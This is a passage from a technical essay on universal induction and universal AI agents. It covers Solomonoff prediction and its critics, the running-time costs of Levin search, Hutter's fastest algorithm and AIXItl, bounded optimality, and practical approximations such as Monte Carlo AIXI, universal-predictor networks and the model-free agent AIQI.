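| A 200-bit rule that the learner can't look up | about 200 bits |
| The same rule, if a 30-bit reference finds it | about 30 bits |
| A million random bits unrelated to the answers | about 0 bits |

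The limit for the two specialists that use a rule stays the same even if the quiz has a million questions. The first specialist's advantage would grow with the quiz if somebody kept adding answers to its code, but nobody can write such a specialist without already having the answers. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a short program, even one that uses random numbers, can't be expected to produce code with much information about the data beyond what *q* already contains. An engineer who has such information can also give it to the universal predictor.

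The bound is therefore an answer to premise 3 as far as data are concerned. A universal predictor can use a rule that nobody built in, and its penalty for starting without the rule is at most the number of bits needed to specify it. The bound does not cover the computing time needed to find the rule, and Ebtekar and colleagues do not analyze the trade-off between time and data.

The bound also applies only to log loss, under which an uncertain predictor can hedge. If the predictor has to commit to 0 or 1, an adversary who knows its probabilities can always choose the other bit. The predictor is then wrong every time, although one of "always 0" and "always 1" would have been right at least half the time. No computable process generates such a sequence, so the limit on mistakes for computable sequences still holds. But AIXI has to commit to actions, so the new bound doesn't protect it from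 a dogmatic prior.

### What the ideal can tell a designer

Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why the universal predictor works. The proof that the predictor is reliable requires only that every hypothesis has some weight, so that enough data can outweigh any initial disadvantage. Other computable ways of distributing the weights would give the same guarantee. He therefore finds it unclear what a preference for simplicity adds.

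His more serious objection uses an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that it never learns. Before each step, we run the predictor and choose as the next bit whichever one it considers less likely, or either if they are tied. The resulting sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. So no computable predictor can eventually learn every computable sequence, and each one has an inductive bias that permanently rules out some patterns.

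Defenders of the universal prior reply that working methods can approximate it. Sterkenburg answers that for any computable method, we can pick a universal computer and resource limits that make it count as an approximation. Approximating the ideal then means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. A designer who wants better guidance has to argue for a particular computer, and Sterkenburg thinks such arguments look "suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

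Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) shows that two common defences of the method conflict. The first is that differences due to the choice of computer disappear in the long run. The second is that we can use approximations, although the ideal method is uncomputable. But no computable approximation behaves like the ideal in the long run, so the first defence doesn't cover the predictors that people can use.

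Ebtekar and colleagues, who cite Sterkenburg, accept that anyone who calls something low in complexity has to say "relative to what, and why". They answer that it is relative to the learner's information vantage point. This is a reasonable way to choose the computer used to measure complexity, because it depends on what the learner has access to and not on a preference for some programming language. It doesn't overcome Putnam's argument. They also present their predictor as the best possible with unlimited computation, not as a practical algorithm.

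They also concede that a learner with limited resources can't commit to a universal prior in advance, because it can't consider all programs at the start and approximating the ideal would keep turning up new candidates. Its inductive bias has to build up over time, much as scientists think of new hypotheses and test them one after another. Sterkenburg advises working out which bias a method has and what kinds of data suit it. The two sides therefore agree that any learner people can run needs a narrower bias than AIXI's, but disagree about whether AIXI's prior helps anyone choose that narrower bias.

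## How long universal solvers take

According to Premise 3, a method cannot use an acceptable amount of computation to exploit structure its makers did not build in. We can't use AIXI to measure how much computation is needed, because no computer can run it. But Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter have designed universal solvers that a computer can run, so we can calculate how long they take. In their basic form, these solvers learn nothing from earlier problems.

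### Universal search

Levin published universal search, also called Levin search, in 1973. It works on problems whose answers are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 are right.

The method runs all possible programs in parallel and checks their outputs. A program of *l* bits gets a share 2^(−*l*) of the computing time, equal to its weight in the universal prior. The checking is essential because an arbitrary program may output anything, as Hutter (2002) points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*.

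Suppose a specialist program for the problem is *l* bits long and needs *t* seconds, including the check. After *T* seconds of universal search, this program has run for 2^(−*l*) · *T* seconds. It therefore finishes by the time *T* reaches

2^*l* · *t*

The search ends sooner if another program finds an answer first. The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including programs nobody has thought of, so universal search does exploit structure that nobody built into it. If the problem consists of XOR constraints, for example, it will eventually run Gaussian elimination to completion. Whether premise 3 holds therefore depends entirely on how long the search takes.

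| Length of a specialist that needs one second | Limit for universal search |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | 12 days |
| 30 bits | 34 years |
| 50 bits | 36 million years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10²² years |

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and few useful programs are that short. The limit in the last row is nearly three trillion times the age of the universe.

An ordinary computer can't run all programs at once, so a practical version works in rounds. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes one that starts with a budget of two steps and doubles it each round. In a round with a budget of *T* steps, each program of *l* bits runs for up to *T* · 2^(−*l*) steps. The earlier rounds together take fewer steps than the last one, so starting over each time at most doubles the total. Rounding the budget up to a power of two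 can double the total again.

How long the search takes to finish a program depends on the program's length and speed. A 20-bit program that takes 2³⁰ steps and a 40-bit program that takes 2¹⁰ steps finish at about the same time, because length plus the base-2 logarithm of the running time is 50 for both. An answer's time-bounded complexity, Kt, is the lowest such total among the programs that produce it. Levin states in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026, a reissue of a 1984 paper) that trying answers in order of Kt is the fastest way to solve any search problem, within a constant factor.

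The specialist's length also depends on the programming language. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) quotes Levin's belief that, with a well-chosen definition of complexity, the constant would not exceed "several tens of bits". That is a small difference for a theory of complexity, but thirty extra bits make universal search take about a billion times longer.

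### Whether a better search could avoid the cost

The factor 2^*l* is only an upper limit, but Silva (2026) proves in *The program is still there* that, in the worst case, a large class of methods cannot do much better. The class contains every method whose only information about a candidate program is a score, such as how much of a target sequence the program reproduces. It includes universal search and methods that imitate evolution.

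The difficulty depends on what Silva calls the coupling width, the largest number of choices that have to change together before the score moves. On a silent ten-wheel combination lock with every digit wrong, nothing happens until all ten wheels are right, so the coupling width is ten. If each wheel clicks at its correct digit, the coupling width is one. When each choice has *d* options, the coupling width is κ and only one joint change improves the score, a fixed search strategy may need

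(*d* − 1)^κ

tries. For the silent lock this is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

People can reduce the search by supplying structure, for example by rewriting the problem so that fewer choices depend on each other. Silva proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of structure they supply removes at most one bit of search. If the shortest program for a sequence has 100 bits and someone supplies 60 bits of structure, at least about 2⁴⁰ candidates (a trillion) remain in the worst case. Without this structure, the bound is close to Levin's factor of 2^*l*. The conditions are fairly strict. For example, the score must record only whether a program reproduces the sequence exactly, and only one program may do so.

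This is the most direct support so far for premise 3, but it doesn't cover methods that read the data instead of just the score. Silva gives an example where the target sequence encodes a hidden binary number of *k* digits. Finding the number by score alone is as hard as finding a single winning string of *k* bits by brute force. A solver that reads the first term of the sequence can work out the number with a few arithmetic operations per digit. Gaussian elimination had the same kind of advantage over solvers that flip bits and count broken constraints.

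The weakness of methods that read the data is that they work only on some problems. Most cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Silva proves that if such functions exist, every polynomial-time method fails on almost all of some family of sequences, even though each sequence has a short, fast program. Silva's own system combines both approaches and carries no knowledge from one sequence to the next. It found programs for 2,383 of 3,914 integer sequences and cellular automata, many of them duplicates. So a solver can do useful work without earlier experience, but it cannot be both fast and universal if one-way functions exist.

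### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search needs answers that are quick to check, and it multiplies the specialist program's running time by a huge factor. Hutter's 2002 algorithm avoids both problems when the task has a precise formal specification. The user supplies a correct program, which may be very slow, and the algorithm looks for faster programs that provably give the same answers, running three processes side by side.

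1. The first gets 10% of the computing time and goes through all possible proofs. When a proof shows that a program always agrees with the user's program and that a certain formula limits its running time, the process adds the program and the formula to a list.
2. The second also gets 10%. It evaluates the formulas for the current input and keeps track of the program with the lowest time limit.
3. The third gets 80%. It runs the best program found so far for one step, then starts again with two steps, four, eight and so on, switching whenever a better program turns up. When a program finishes, the algorithm outputs the answer and stops.

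Let *p* be any program that provably solves the problem, with a provable time limit *t*ₚ(*x*) on input *x*. Hutter proves that his algorithm takes at most

5 · *t*ₚ(*x*) + *d*ₚ · (time to compute *t*ₚ(*x*)) + *c*ₚ

The factor of 5 comes from the third process, which gets 80% of the computing time. Because it restarts with doubled budgets, it can run for up to four times *t*ₚ(*x*), and 4 / 0.8 = 5. The numbers *d*ₚ and *c*ₚ depend on the program but not on the input, so for large enough inputs the first term usually dominates.

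The exponential slowdown is now in the two constants. The first process may have to check every shorter proof before it reaches the right one, so *c*ₚ contains the factor 2^(*n*+1), where *n* is the length of the proof in bits. For a 1,000-bit proof this factor is 2¹⁰⁰¹, or about 2 × 10³⁰¹. A thousand bits is 125 characters, and a formal proof that a useful program is correct would usually be much longer. The other constant, *d*ₚ, is 40 times 2 to the power of the combined length of the program and its time formula.

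Hutter's example is multiplying two tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns. The standard method takes about 2*n*³ steps. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes about *c* · *n*^2.81 steps for some constant *c*. Nobody knew in 2002 whether a program existed that needed only about *n*² log *n* steps. If one exists and can be proved to work, Hutter's algorithm already takes at most five times as long on large enough tables, even if nobody has discovered the program.

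Hutter chose this example partly as a warning about large constant factors. He wrote that people didn't use Strassen's method in practice because *c* was so large that the standard method was faster for every table size they encountered. If *c* were 10, Strassen's method would be faster only on tables with several thousand rows. Computer scientists often write running times in O() notation, which leaves out constant factors. Hutter calls this potentially "severely misleading", since even 10⁴² counts as O(1). He describes his own bounds for *c*ₚ and *d*ₚ as tremendous.

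Hutter also proves that one of the shortest programs for a task is as fast as any other, up to the same factor and constants. We can build it by attaching his search algorithm to the shortest correct program, which adds only a fixed number of bits. Beyond that factor, a longer program with more built-in knowledge can save only a limited number of steps, however large the inputs become. But if that number is around 10³⁰¹, the task is feasible only with the built-in knowledge.

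Chedid proposes a variation that searches through proofs in rounds, and reports a running time of about *n*² times that of the best program, where *n* is again the length of the proof. This bound has no exponential factor, but the analysis assumes that the search stops before its budget exceeds the best program's time limit. The method doesn't check proofs of *n* bits until the budget reaches 2^*n* steps. With a 1,000-bit proof, the bound therefore applies only to tasks on which even the best program needs at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

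### AIXI*tl*

AIXI*tl* applies a similar idea to agents. Hutter first considered limiting the universal prior to programs of at most *l* bits and *t* steps, and then planning as AIXI does. This agent would take 2^*l* times as long as one that knew its environment and planned by brute force. He rejected the design because brute-force planning is too low a standard. In chess, for example, a brute-force planner with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly.

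AIXI*tl* instead searches among complete policies, which may choose their actions by any method. Each policy must also output an estimate of its future reward. Before its first action, the agent goes through all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the policies of at most *l* bits that provably never overestimate their expected reward under the universal prior. In each cycle, it runs each remaining policy for up to *t* steps and takes the action chosen by the policy with the highest estimate.

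Hutter proves that AIXI*tl*'s estimate is always at least as high as that of any policy within the three limits on length, time and proof. If some computable policy outperforms humans and can justify its choices in this way, AIXI*tl* can do the same, given enough time. But the theorem compares guaranteed rewards, so a policy that plays excellent chess but can't prove anything about its results gets no credit. Hutter adds that AIXI*tl* may switch policies halfway through a plan, which is risky because players usually find it hard to take over someone else's game.

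AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, takes time on the order of *t* · 2^*l* to choose each action, where *l* is the maximum length of a policy in bits and *t* is the time allowed for each policy. With policies of up to 100 bits and one second for each, a single action takes about 4 × 10²² years. AIXItl must also search through proofs before its first action, which takes on the order of 10³⁰⁷ steps if the proofs have up to 1,000 bits. Hutter thinks a direct implementation would suit toy environments at best.

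*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposes agents without a separate time limit for each candidate program. Such an agent stops computing only when it has to act, so it can try more programs in the time available. But according to the paper, the agent still has to simulate its environment many times at every step.

RSA encryption illustrates how different AIXI and AIXI*tl* are. Anyone who can find the two prime factors of a public number can read a message encrypted with RSA. A short program can describe this procedure, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it, and it can factor the number because it has unlimited computing power. Hutter says that no practical amount of preparation would enable AIXI*tl* to find the factors.

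### Only a constant factor, and still too slow

Universal search is hopelessly slow, as critics say, even though defenders are right that it is only a constant factor slower than the best program. The factor 2^*l* is constant because it depends on the length of the specialist, which stays the same as the problems grow.

For example, suppose the shortest program for Gaussian elimination has 1,000 bits. Universal search then needs at most about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ · *N*³ steps for an XOR problem with *N* variables. Trying every combination of values takes up to 2^*N* steps. Universal search has the smaller maximum once there are more than about 1,030 variables, and the gap grows without limit as *N* increases. But at 1,030 variables both maximums are about 10³¹⁰ steps, while Gaussian elimination alone needs about a billion.

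The constant factor doesn't matter for some theoretical questions. If any algorithm solves NP-complete problems such as 3-SAT in polynomial time, universal search also does so whenever a solution exists, because multiplying a polynomial running time by a constant leaves it polynomial. In that case people already have the algorithm they are looking for, but the constant makes it too slow to use.

For someone who needs an answer, the constant factor matters most. Schmidhuber illustrates this in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* with an Olympic 100-metre final, where the last runner may be only a constant factor slower than the winner. He also estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at physical limits, might in one minute find a 200-bit program that takes 10²⁰ steps to run. He expects that even such a machine would still fail to find 300-bit programs centuries from now.

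Hutter's algorithm can reuse work when the user has many inputs of the same kind. Its search through proofs, the slowest part, doesn't depend on the input, so the algorithm can save its progress and do the search only once, though this helps only if the search finishes.

### Universal search with care

Hutter answers the complaint about constants by saying that people have used Levin search successfully "when handled with care", and he cites Schmidhuber's work. The best-documented case is the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, or more than a billion for 30 disks.

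Planning programs that searched through sequences of moves tended to fail on the Towers of Hanoi above 15 disks. Schmidhuber's solver searched through programs instead, which suits the puzzle much better because a very short program can generate the moves for any number of disks: it moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top. On a personal computer, the solver found a ten-instruction program that works for every number of disks, and ran it on puzzles of up to 30. The run took four days, including practice on an easier task, which made the search about a thousand times faster.

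Schmidhuber acknowledges that he helped the solver by giving it instructions for moving a disk and for swapping the roles of two pegs, and by making these instructions more likely than others. Even so, without the practice it failed to solve puzzles with more than three disks within a week. The essential part of the final program then had a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, equivalent to a length of about 44 bits, and Schmidhuber estimates that finding it would have taken several years. If the language had contained only the seven instructions used in this part, the part would have been about 20 bits long, and he expects that the solver would have needed less than an hour for the ten-disk puzzle.

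This experiment shows that universal search can work when the solution is a few dozen bits long in a language people have chosen. With 40 disks, the constant also stops mattering, because moving them would take about fifty times as many steps as the entire four-day run. A solver given the program in advance would save hardly any time. But the program was short largely because of the choice of language, and the people who chose it knew what the problem was. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against premise 3.

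### The best program for a given machine

If no computer can run the ideal agent, and the computable versions are too slow, we may need a different definition of the ideal. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object to any standard that ignores the time an agent spends thinking. A chess program that always finds the right move in the end may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and so lose every game on time. They propose bounded optimality, which asks for the best program that a particular machine can run:

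*p*_opt = argmax_*p* V(*p*, *M*, **E**)

Here *M* is the machine, **E** is a class of environments, and V is the average score of program *p*, weighted by how likely each environment is. A program scores low if its answers come too late.

Some program always meets this standard. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. Some of these play legal chess, and at least one must have the best average result against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules.

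The best program depends on the environments it runs in. In another of their examples, an agent can use three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent has exactly 8 seconds, it should run the slowest rule and get an answer worth 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds, the slowest rule averages only 0.21 because it often finishes too late. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule averages 0.25.

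Under bounded optimality, the definition of a good solver therefore depends again on the structure of the problems. The best program is defined only for a specified class of environments, and it will exploit whatever those environments have in common. This agrees with premise 1. It also makes the goal of finding one best method for everything harder to state, because the best program changes with the machine and with the probabilities of the problems.

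The definition doesn't include a method for finding the best program. Russell and Subramanian prove that they can build one for simple agents that choose among ready-made rules, such as a machine that sorts mail. They do not claim to have one for chess. Going through every program that fits in the memory would bring back the exponential running time of universal search.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, compares systems across many amounts of work instead of on one machine. His measure, grasp, is the performance a system can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed amount of outside information. The information must be fixed because a hint can replace a lot of work. A system with little grasp can still succeed by doing a large amount of work, which Sunehag calls grind. Universal search is an extreme case of grind.

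Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, under which a program counts as good if, on a machine *k* times as fast, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine. They would accept this unless *k* were enormous. They show that one program can meet this standard for any deadline. It runs a program designed for a very short deadline, then one for twice that time, then four times, and so on. If each of these is the best for its own deadline, a machine four times as fast is enough. This generality takes little extra computation because the method starts with a good program for each deadline, whereas universal search has to find its programs among all possible ones.

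## Working programs that approximate AIXI

AIXI*tl* considers every policy up to a certain length, which makes it far too slow to use. Other approximations drop most of AIXI's hypotheses but keep its overall design. Some of them run on ordinary computers, so we can see how well they do on particular problems and which assumptions their makers had to add.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presents the first agent based on AIXI that was fast enough to test. AIXI predicts by combining the predictions of all programs, and it plans by considering every possible future. The agent replaces both steps with methods that need less computation.

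For prediction, they replaced the programs with prediction suffix trees. A tree of this kind predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and may look further back in some cases than in others. For example, a tree for the weather might look only at today if it is raining, but also at yesterday if it is dry. Each branch ends in a leaf, which counts the bits that have followed that pattern. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the leaf gives the next bit a probability of

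(*b* + ½) / (*a* + *b* + 1)

of being 1. After three ones and a zero, this is 0.7.

The agent mixes all the trees that look back at most *D* bits. A tree *M* starts with weight 2^(−Γ(*M*)), where Γ(*M*) is the number of bits needed to describe its shape, so larger trees start with less weight, as longer programs do in AIXI. The rule for choosing an action has the same form as AIXI's, except for the last sum:

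AIXI: Σ_ρ 2^(−K(ρ)) ρ(percepts | actions)

Monte Carlo AIXI: Σ_*M* 2^(−Γ(*M*)) Pr(percepts | *M*, actions)

Suppose *D* is 1 and the bits alternate between 0 and 1. There are two possible trees, which start with equal weight. The first predicts each bit without using earlier bits, and the second uses the previous bit. After ten bits, the odds are 252 to 1 in favour of the second tree, even though the agent was not told that the bits alternate.

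There are 26 trees for *D* = 3 and 458,330 for *D* = 5, and each further bit roughly squares the number. But a method called context tree weighting computes the whole mixture exactly, in a number of steps proportional to *D* for each bit. At every point where a tree could branch, it averages two possibilities, stopping there or looking one bit further back:

P(node) = ½ P(stop here) + ½ P(left branch) × P(right branch)

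This works because the trees share branches, so one calculation can be reused for a huge number of them. The method is fast because its set of hypotheses has a structure that arbitrary programs lack.

For planning, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. In each simulation, the tree mixture makes up the percepts that might follow the agent's actions, and the agent records the total reward. It then favours actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried, by choosing the one with the highest value of

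average reward so far (scaled from 0 to 1) + *C* √(ln *T* / *T*ₐ)

Here *T* is the number of simulations that have reached this point, *T*ₐ is the number of those that then tried action *a*, and *C* controls how much the agent explores. Suppose *C* is 1, and the agent has tried one action 80 times with an average of 0.6 and another 20 times with an average of 0.5. Their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the agent tries the second action next.

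In noughts and crosses, with nine actions and 19,683 possible observations, planning nine moves ahead exactly could mean considering about 10⁴⁷ futures. While it was learning, the agent used only 500 simulations per move.

Veness and colleagues also proved that the predictions converge if the next percept depends only on a limited number of recent cycles and the rules never change. The total squared error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of cycles. They argue that if the agent can also recover from any mistake, its average reward approaches the best possible, though they admit that this argument isn't completely rigorous.

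### Results on nine small problems

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems. In each one, the agent first explored, often at random, to build its model. They then turned exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table gives the resources the agent needed to play well on eight of the problems, and the reward it earned.

| Problem | Bits of history used | Steps planned ahead | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Average reward per cycle |
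|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with four cells | 32 | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 96 | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 96 | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 96 | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 64 | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 42 | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 |

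In several cases we can compare the reward with a known standard. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. This earns 0.25 per round on average, which is what the agent scored.

In the grid, the agent gets a reward for reaching the bottom right corner and then lands in a random cell, but it can't see where it is. Alternating between right and down earns an average of about 0.24 per move, and the agent earned the same. In noughts and crosses, a win is worth 2 and takes at least three moves, so no player can average more than 0.67 per move. The agent averaged 0.60 against an opponent that moved at random.

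Kuhn poker is played with three cards (a king, a queen and a jack), and each player can only bet or pass. The agent moved second against an opponent that played an optimal strategy. The most it could earn on average was 1/18, or about 0.056, per round. It matched this to two decimal places, but needed five million rounds to do so, even though it faced only six situations, one for each combination of its own card and the opponent's bet or pass. AIXI's guarantees are about learning from little data, but this approximation sometimes needs a lot.

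In the tiger problem, one door hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Listening gives a reward of −1 and correctly reports which door hides the tiger 85% of the time. Opening the tiger's door gives −100, and finding the gold gives 10. A player who listens until one door has been reported as the tiger's two more times than the other, then opens the other door, averages about 1.08 per cycle. The agent averaged 1.12, and chance could explain the difference.

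The extended version of the tiger problem shows why tree search matters. The agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while sitting, and must stand up before opening a door. It averaged 3.97 with tree search and −0.97 with a simpler planner, which used the same learned model but varied only the first move of each simulation and chose the rest at random. On five of the eight problems, the two planners scored within 0.01 of each other. Veness and colleagues think this is because their problems mostly test learning rather than long plans.

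The rival agents were U-Tree, which divides its history into a small number of states that help it predict reward, and Active-LZ, which predicts with a technique from file compression. Monte Carlo AIXI matched or beat both on every problem where the team compared them. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and couldn't handle noughts and crosses, because it has to list every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree did well on most problems but was too slow to run for long. It had no public version, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own and tuned it for each problem, and the comparison depends partly on how well they did this.

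The ninth problem was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent didn't know the layout of the maze and saw only nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight, and some clues about food. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, when it's safe to do so. Its play kept improving with more experience and more simulations. Nobody knows the best possible score, so we can't tell how far below it the agent scored.

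### The structure that people put back

The designers gave the agent no knowledge specific to any one game, such as the rules of poker or the opponent's habit in rock-paper-scissors. The agent discovered regularities as it played. But the designers did supply more general assumptions, which had to suit the games.

One assumption is that the recent past is enough to predict the future. In Pac-Man, an action, an observation and a reward take up 26 bits, so a history of 96 bits covers fewer than four moves. The agent can't remember a ghost it saw ten moves ago. Veness and colleagues report that the agent sometimes became erratic in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Its short memory may be the reason, because its last few percepts there would give it very little information.

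Some simple rules also need very large trees. Suppose a reward arrives whenever the last 32 bits contain an odd number of 1s. A short program can compute this rule, so AIXI would learn it quickly. A tree needs a separate leaf for each of about 4.3 billion patterns, and the prediction at each leaf improves only when its own pattern occurs. Veness and colleagues accept that their agent will do badly when no tree of limited depth predicts the environment well, and that it would need "prohibitive amounts of experience" when only a very large tree does. They say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

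The encoding of the observations also provides structure. In Pac-Man, the agent received 16 bits per move that people had chosen because they matter in the game, such as whether food lies within two, three or four steps. An agent that received the pixels on the screen would first have had to learn to recognize what they showed. The agent also has a separate set of trees for each bit of a percept, which helps because a bit in a given position means the same thing in every percept.

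People also chose the settings for each problem. The agent planned two steps ahead in poker, where each round ends after one of its actions, and twelve steps ahead in the grid. The length of its history and its rate of exploration also varied. AIXI needs no exploration setting, but Monte Carlo AIXI can't plan far enough ahead to work out when exploring is worthwhile, so during training it tried random actions at a rate people chose.

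### Networks trained on the outputs of random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to keep a much wider range of hypotheses by training neural networks on the output of random programs. If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin toss, a given sequence is printed with exactly the probability that the universal prior gives it. A network that learned to predict these outputs perfectly would therefore predict as Solomonoff induction does. Running the programs takes a lot of computation, but this happens during training, and afterwards the network predicts quickly.

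Some programs never stop, so the team limited each one to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. They proved that the trained predictor approaches Solomonoff's as these limits and the amount of data grow. The proof assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it. They call these assumptions unrealistic.

The experiments used programs written in a language with seven instructions to train several kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind today's language models. Each network was trained on about 64 million sequences. For comparison, other networks were trained on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and on sequences from random suffix trees. Context tree weighting is the best possible predictor for the suffix-tree sequences, and the largest transformer matched it. This suggests that a network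 can learn to mix hypotheses as Solomonoff induction requires, at least over a class as simple as suffix trees.

There is no such standard for the outputs of random programs, because nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions. The team used a shortened version of the program behind each sequence to work out an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit without seeing the programs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because other programs may print the same sequence and the ideal predictor would gain from all of them, which makes the limit loose.

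A better test of generality is whether the networks can use what they learned on other problems. Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs, another type of network, gained the most on the suffix-tree sequences. But transformers failed when the sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of the 256 they had trained on. A program that prints an endless pattern doesn't change after 256 symbols, so a predictor that had found the program would have kept predicting correctly.

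Good predictions alone don't show that a network has found the underlying program. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that predictive success is "compatible with, but not diagnostic of, Solomonoff-like induction". Ordinary file compression also favours simple data, but does so by finding repeated phrases. A short program can print the digits of π, for example, but the digits contain no statistical pattern that such a compressor could use.

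The choice of programs brought assumptions back in. Most random programs do nothing of interest, and Grau-Moya and colleagues found that drawing them from a non-uniform distribution produced 137 times as many interesting ones. They proved that the resulting predictor is still universal, as long as the distribution is computable, every program has some chance of being drawn, and that chance shrinks towards zero as programs get longer. But a huge range of distributions meet these conditions, so the theorem doesn't help much in choosing one. They add that random programs don't necessarily favour the tasks people care about, and they would like to learn a distribution that does.

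### How much a small training error matters

In practice, training never produces the ideal predictor exactly. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) left open how much of the theory still holds when training is imperfect. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* gives a first answer.

Let η be the number of extra bits of log loss that the trained predictor suffers compared with the ideal one, on average over the training distribution. Let *w* be the weight of a particular environment in that distribution. The total squared error in this environment is then at most about

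1.1 × ( log₂(1/*w*) + η/*w* )

The ideal predictor's error also has an upper limit proportional to the first term. The second term comes from the approximation, and it grows much faster than the first as environments become rarer. The table shows both limits when η is only 0.01 bits.

| Weight of the environment | Limit for the ideal predictor | Limit for the trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in a thousand) | 7 | 22 |
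| 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) | 14 | about 11,500 |
| 2⁻³⁰ (about one in a billion) | 21 | about 12 million |

Under the universal prior, the second term is roughly η · 2^K for an environment with K bits of complexity, so the error can grow exponentially with complexity. The paper proves that nobody can improve this bound by more than a constant factor.

The average case is far better. If each environment is as common in use as it was in training, imperfect training adds at most 0.69η to the expected error, or about 0.007 in this example.

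Training more on an important group of tasks can protect it. If the group makes up a fraction λ of the training data, its bound depends on λ, not on how rare the tasks originally were. When λ is 10%, the loss from approximation is small again. But someone has to know which tasks matter, and training on them builds knowledge of those tasks into the predictor through its data.

The choice of universal computer also matters more for a trained predictor than for the ideal one. If translating between two computers takes *c* bits, training a predictor with one and testing it with the other may multiply its training error by up to about 4^*c*. For a ten-bit translation, this is a factor of about a million.

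### An agent that doesn't model its environment

AIXI and Monte Carlo AIXI predict what the environment will do and then plan. Many practical learning systems instead learn directly how much reward each action tends to bring. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, the first agent of this type proven to do well in general environments.

AIQI uses universal induction to predict its own future reward. For each available action, it estimates the total reward over the next *H* steps after taking that action and then continuing as usual. It picks the action with the highest estimate, but acts at random a small fraction of the time. It can't check an estimate until *H* steps later, so it learns from past rewards that it inserts into its history at regular intervals.

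Kim and Lee prove that, in each environment in the class AIQI can handle, its shortfall eventually stays below any margin ε its designer chooses, with probability 1. AIXI can't meet this standard for margins below 1/4, because it never acts at random. But the shortfall counts only the reward that is still available, so an agent that falls into a trap can still meet the standard, as with BayesExp.

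AIQI remains theoretical, partly because universal induction is uncomputable and the proof gives no bound on how long "eventually" might be. The proof also requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true pattern of its future rewards, which depends on its behaviour and therefore on its own predictions. Kim and Lee meet this condition by assuming a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Under the proof's settings, for a margin of 0.1, with each reward worth 1% less than the one before, the agent would have to predict its rewards 917 steps ahead and act at random at most once in 10,000 steps.

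Unlike AIXI, AIQI can misjudge a task's value when it learns from another agent's experience. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 if every step is right, and a safe alternative always gives 0.2. If AIQI learns from the records of an agent that completed the task only 10% of the time, it values the task at 0.1 and chooses the alternative. An agent with a model of the environment could work out that doing every step correctly gives a reward of 1.

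Kim and Lee also tested a computable version on the biased rock-paper-scissors game, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Given the same computing time, it did better than Monte Carlo AIXI because it doesn't have to simulate futures before each move. They note that Monte Carlo AIXI can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. To make their version computable, they replaced universal induction with context tree weighting and set the history length and horizon separately for each game. It therefore relies on the same assumptions as Monte Carlo AIXI, even though the theory behind it is quite different.

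### Did the generality survive?

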